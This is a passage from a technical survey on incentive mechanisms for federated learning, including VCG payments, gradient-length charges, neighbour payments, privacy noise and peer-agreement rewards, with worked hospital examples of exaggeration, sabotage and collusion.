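The extra training runs give the hospitals a new way to cheat. In the run without the third hospital, the first hospital's answers affect only what the third one pays. If the first hospital claims that its cost at the resulting model is −100 instead of 0, the third hospital's payment rises from 2 to 102.

In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks with Self-interested Agents*, Zhong and Angeli (2025) assume that participants also like to hurt each other when they lose nothing by it. They show that if participants can use a different cost function in each run, an outcome is stable only if a single participant joins and chooses the model alone. Everyone else stays away to avoid enormous payments.

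The remedy is to check that each participant's reports are consistent. Participants send the central authority their gradients and current models from every run, and a filter checks whether one convex function could have produced them all. For example, a convex function of one variable can't have a slope of 4 at x = 0 and a slope of 2 at x = 1, because its slope never falls as x rises. The authority also compares the costs that participants report for the different runs. Any inconsistency adds more than 1 to what the participant must pay, which exceeds the most it could otherwise gain by deviating, a tolerance below 1.

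The filter doesn't test whether the cost function is true, so a participant can still invent a convex one and use it everywhere. The ordinary VCG payment makes that lie unprofitable.

A hospital can still misreport its cost out of spite to raise another hospital's payment. The first hospital's cost at the chosen model of 1 is 1, with a slope of 2. A convex function with that value and slope can be as low as −1 at 0, so the hospital can claim −1 there instead of the true 0. If the first and second hospitals both do this, the third hospital's payment rises by 2 and its total becomes 8. This is still below the 9 it would have by staying out, consistent with Zhong and Angeli's proof that joining remains worthwhile.

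The proofs assume strongly convex costs and participants who choose their strategy before training starts and avoid anything that might trigger the filter. Zhong and Angeli leave participants who adapt during training to future work. They tested four electric vehicles coordinating their charging over 24 hours, rather than a machine learning problem. Each run had 300 calculation steps, and the filter was active only from step 296. Each vehicle did best with its true parameters, and a vehicle that tried to harm the others lost more than they did.

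### Charging for the length of an update

A simpler approach is to charge participants whose updates are longer than the others'. Dorner and colleagues studied incentives to manipulate updates in 2023, for competitors whose data come from the same distribution. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, consider participants with different data. In each round, participant i pays

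C × (‖mᵢ‖² − the average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the others)

where m is the gradient a participant sends and C sets the price. A negative result means that the participant receives money. The payments always add up to zero, and the server needs no extra training runs.

When all three hospitals report honestly, the model settles at 1 and their gradients are 2, 2 and −4. The third hospital pays C × (16 − 4) = 12C per round, and the other two receive 6C each. If the third hospital multiplies its gradients by 4, the model settles at 2, where the hospitals send 4, 4 and −8, and the third hospital pays 48C per round.

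Exaggerating now costs more, but the honest hospital was already paying 12C every round just because its patients are different. Chakarov and colleagues' bound on payments grows with the differences between participants for the same reason. VCG also charges the third hospital when it is honest, but only for its measured effect on the others.

Their theorem states that if everyone else is honest, a participant can gain only a limited amount by lying, and that its best strategy is close to honesty. This is weaker than the VCG guarantee, which holds whatever the others do. The limit also depends on a product with one factor for each later round,

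2(1 − 2γm + γ²H²)

where γ is now the learning rate and m and H are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the loss. If H is more than about 1.4 times m, every factor is above 1 and the product grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The price C in the theorem grows with this product too, so the guarantee says little about long training runs.

The experiments are more encouraging. Chakarov and colleagues used a constant price and trained neural networks with three participants, one of whom exaggerated. Training took 10,650 rounds for recognising handwritten characters, and 3,550 rounds each for predicting the next character in Shakespeare and judging the sentiment of tweets. On the first two tasks, exaggerating was profitable without a charge but became unprofitable when the price was high enough. On the tweets, there was little to gain from exaggerating even without a charge.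 The payments also worked when the server used a coordinate-wise median, which already made exaggerating less rewarding.

### Payments between neighbours

Chen and Wang remove the server altogether. Participants exchange models with their neighbours, and each neighbour can calculate how abruptly a participant's model is changing:

Δᵢ = ‖θᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − 2θᵢ,ₜ + θᵢ,ₜ₋₁‖²

where θᵢ,ₜ is participant i's model in round t. If a one-parameter model goes from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.2, Δ is zero. If it goes from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.5, Δ is 0.3² = 0.09. In each pair of neighbours, the one with the larger Δ pays the other C times the difference. Both can compute the amount, so neither can misstate it, and all the money stays in the group.

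Honest participants' expected payments shrink to zero as training settles, so an unusual hospital doesn't keep paying forever. The price C rises during training to keep manipulation unprofitable as the steps get smaller. Chen and Wang prove that, with convex losses, the models still converge to the exact optimum and a participant's total gain from manipulation stays finite however long training lasts. They criticise earlier server-based schemes for not keeping this gain finite. A tighter limit on the gain requires a higher price, which they acknowledge may put some participants off joining.

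Experiments tested the payment scheme on handwritten characters and Shakespeare text, with five participants in a ring, two of whom manipulated their gradients. Without payments, exaggerating gradients and adding noise to them were both profitable. With a high enough price, honesty was the most profitable choice. The theorems don't cover these experiments because the models were neural networks.

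Both schemes assume that a participant never sends less than its true gradient. Chen and Wang argue that sending less would only reduce the participant's influence. But when the server charges for the gradient's length, sending less also saves money. If the third hospital halves its gradient when the model is at 1, its payment under Chakarov and colleagues' rule falls from 12C to zero in that round. A hospital with unusual data might therefore understate its gradient, and the model would lose some information that only this hospital has.

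### Truthfulness through added noise

*Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, 2025) reduces the gain from lying with random noise instead of payments. The noise is added to everything participants send each other. The method uses *joint differential privacy*, which requires that changing one participant's input hardly changes the probabilities of the others' results. If a lie barely affects what the others do, the liar gains little from it.

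The main example is again electric vehicles, whose owners share information about their electricity use to plan when to charge. An owner who wants cheap electricity after midnight can claim to need a lot of it then, so that the others charge earlier. Each owner gets a separate charging plan, which may depend fully on that owner's input.

This is harder to apply to federated learning because everyone gets the same model, so hiding one participant's influence on the others' results means hiding its influence on that model. The only hospital with data on a rare disease could then contribute very little to the model, even if it was honest.

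The guarantee is also weak. It limits the gain from lying to

η = (L₁ + L₂L₃)D + 2εB

where ε measures the privacy, B is the largest possible size of a participant's cost, D is the width of the set of allowed decisions, and the three L's limit how fast the costs and the shared total can change. More noise makes ε smaller but doesn't affect the first term. Suppose a participant's cost is (x − 3)², where x is its own decision and lies between 0 and 3. The slope can be as large as 6, so the first term is at least 6 × 3 = 18. But the cost is never above 9, so no lie could gain more than 9 anyway.

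Accuracy also suffers. The truthfulness theorem requires training steps that shrink so quickly that the algorithm may stop short of the best solution, while the theorem on exact convergence requires steps that shrink more slowly, so no setting satisfies both. In a simulation of 100,000 vehicles, where groups of 10,000 misreported their electricity use, the liars gained less than they did under a standard algorithm, but the settings that satisfied the truthfulness theorem gave a noticeably worse charging plan.

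### Paying participants who agree

The schemes so far discourage participants from exaggerating, but a server may also want to reward useful work when it has no reference data. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, pay participants for agreeing with each other. The participants either label the examples in a public dataset, which doesn't need correct labels, or report whether each parameter should go up or down. The payment works like this:

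1. The server pairs two participants and picks a task that both have done. They earn 1 if their answers match.
2. It then picks a different task for each of them and compares those two answers. They lose 1 if these match.

The second step removes the reward for agreeing by chance. Suppose two answers are equally common and an honest partner is right 80 percent of the time:

| Strategy | Chance of a match on the same task | Chance of a match on different tasks | Average reward |
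|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always gives the same answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reverses every answer | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

An older version of the method first estimates from the reports which answers tend to occur together. A participant that reverses all its answers still gets full payment, because its "yes" reliably occurs with the others' "no". Witt and colleagues instead reward only identical answers. In their experiment, a participant that reversed the signs of its updates damaged the model. It still got its full reward under the older version, but got less than the others under the new one.

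The method requires matching answers to occur more often than by chance, and every pair of different answers to occur less often. With two possible answers, participants must therefore be right more than half the time. Witt and colleagues report that the condition also held in tests with very uneven data. For two equally common answers with symmetric errors, they prove that honesty is profitable as long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

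But a condition that holds on average can fail for a rare kind of input. If the other hospitals can only guess about a rare disease, the specialist hospital earns nothing for correct answers about it. If they usually mistake it for something else and are right only 30 percent of the time, the specialist's answer has a 0.38 chance of matching theirs. The specialist then loses 0.12 per task on average and would earn more by copying their mistake.

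Rewarding signs also doesn't discourage exaggeration, because multiplying an update by ten leaves every sign the same. The server has to limit the length of updates separately or use only their signs in training.

### Saboteurs with an outside motive

Under VCG, a participant that moves the hospitals' model to 3 pays 18. A competitor that would earn 20 from the damage will still do it, and its payment goes to the server rather than to the harmed hospitals.

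A server could raise the price, and Chakarov and colleagues' theory allows for participants who want others to do badly. But the price has to be high enough to deter the participant with the most to gain, and the server may not know how high that is. The same price also applies to honest participants with unusual data.

Raising the price doesn't deter an attack that carries no extra charge. A reversed gradient has the same length as the true one, so a saboteur who sends it pays no more in that round than an honest participant would. Chen and Wang exclude saboteurs from their analysis and note that one might even earn money by always sending very small gradients. A limit on what each update can do is therefore still needed alongside payments.

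### Collusion and false identities

VCG makes honesty best for each participant acting alone, but two participants can gain by lying together. Suppose four hospitals have best values of 0, 0, 3 and 3. If all four report honestly, the model is 1.5, and the last two each have a cost of 2.25 and a payment of 0.75, for a total of 3. If the last two both report 4.5, the model moves to 2.25 and each one's total falls to 2.25. The server calculates each colluder's payment partly from the other's exaggerated report, which makes the shift look less harmful than it is.

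One participant can do the same by registering under several names. In the original example with best values of 0, 0 and 3, suppose the third hospital takes part as k separate hospitals that all send the same report, and the server counts them equally. Moving the model to x then costs it 4x²/(k(k + 1)) in total. The table shows the price of getting exactly the model it wants, x = 3:

| Identities | Report from each | Total payment |
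|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.33 |

With ten identities, the reports are barely exaggerated and the payment is almost nothing. When the server leaves out one identity, the other nine keep the model nearly the same, so each appears to have had hardly any effect.

Peer-agreement rewards fail in a similar way when false identities outnumber honest participants, because the false identities can agree with each other on any answer. Chen and colleagues count resistance to collusion as an advantage of adding noise, although without payments participants also have less reason to take part.

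Hospitals that sign a contract can check who the other members are. This makes false identities difficult, but it doesn't stop two real members from colluding. In an open system such as Gauntlet, one person can run many peers. The server then can't assume that only one participant is manipulating, and data that seem to come from several independent sources may all come from the same person.
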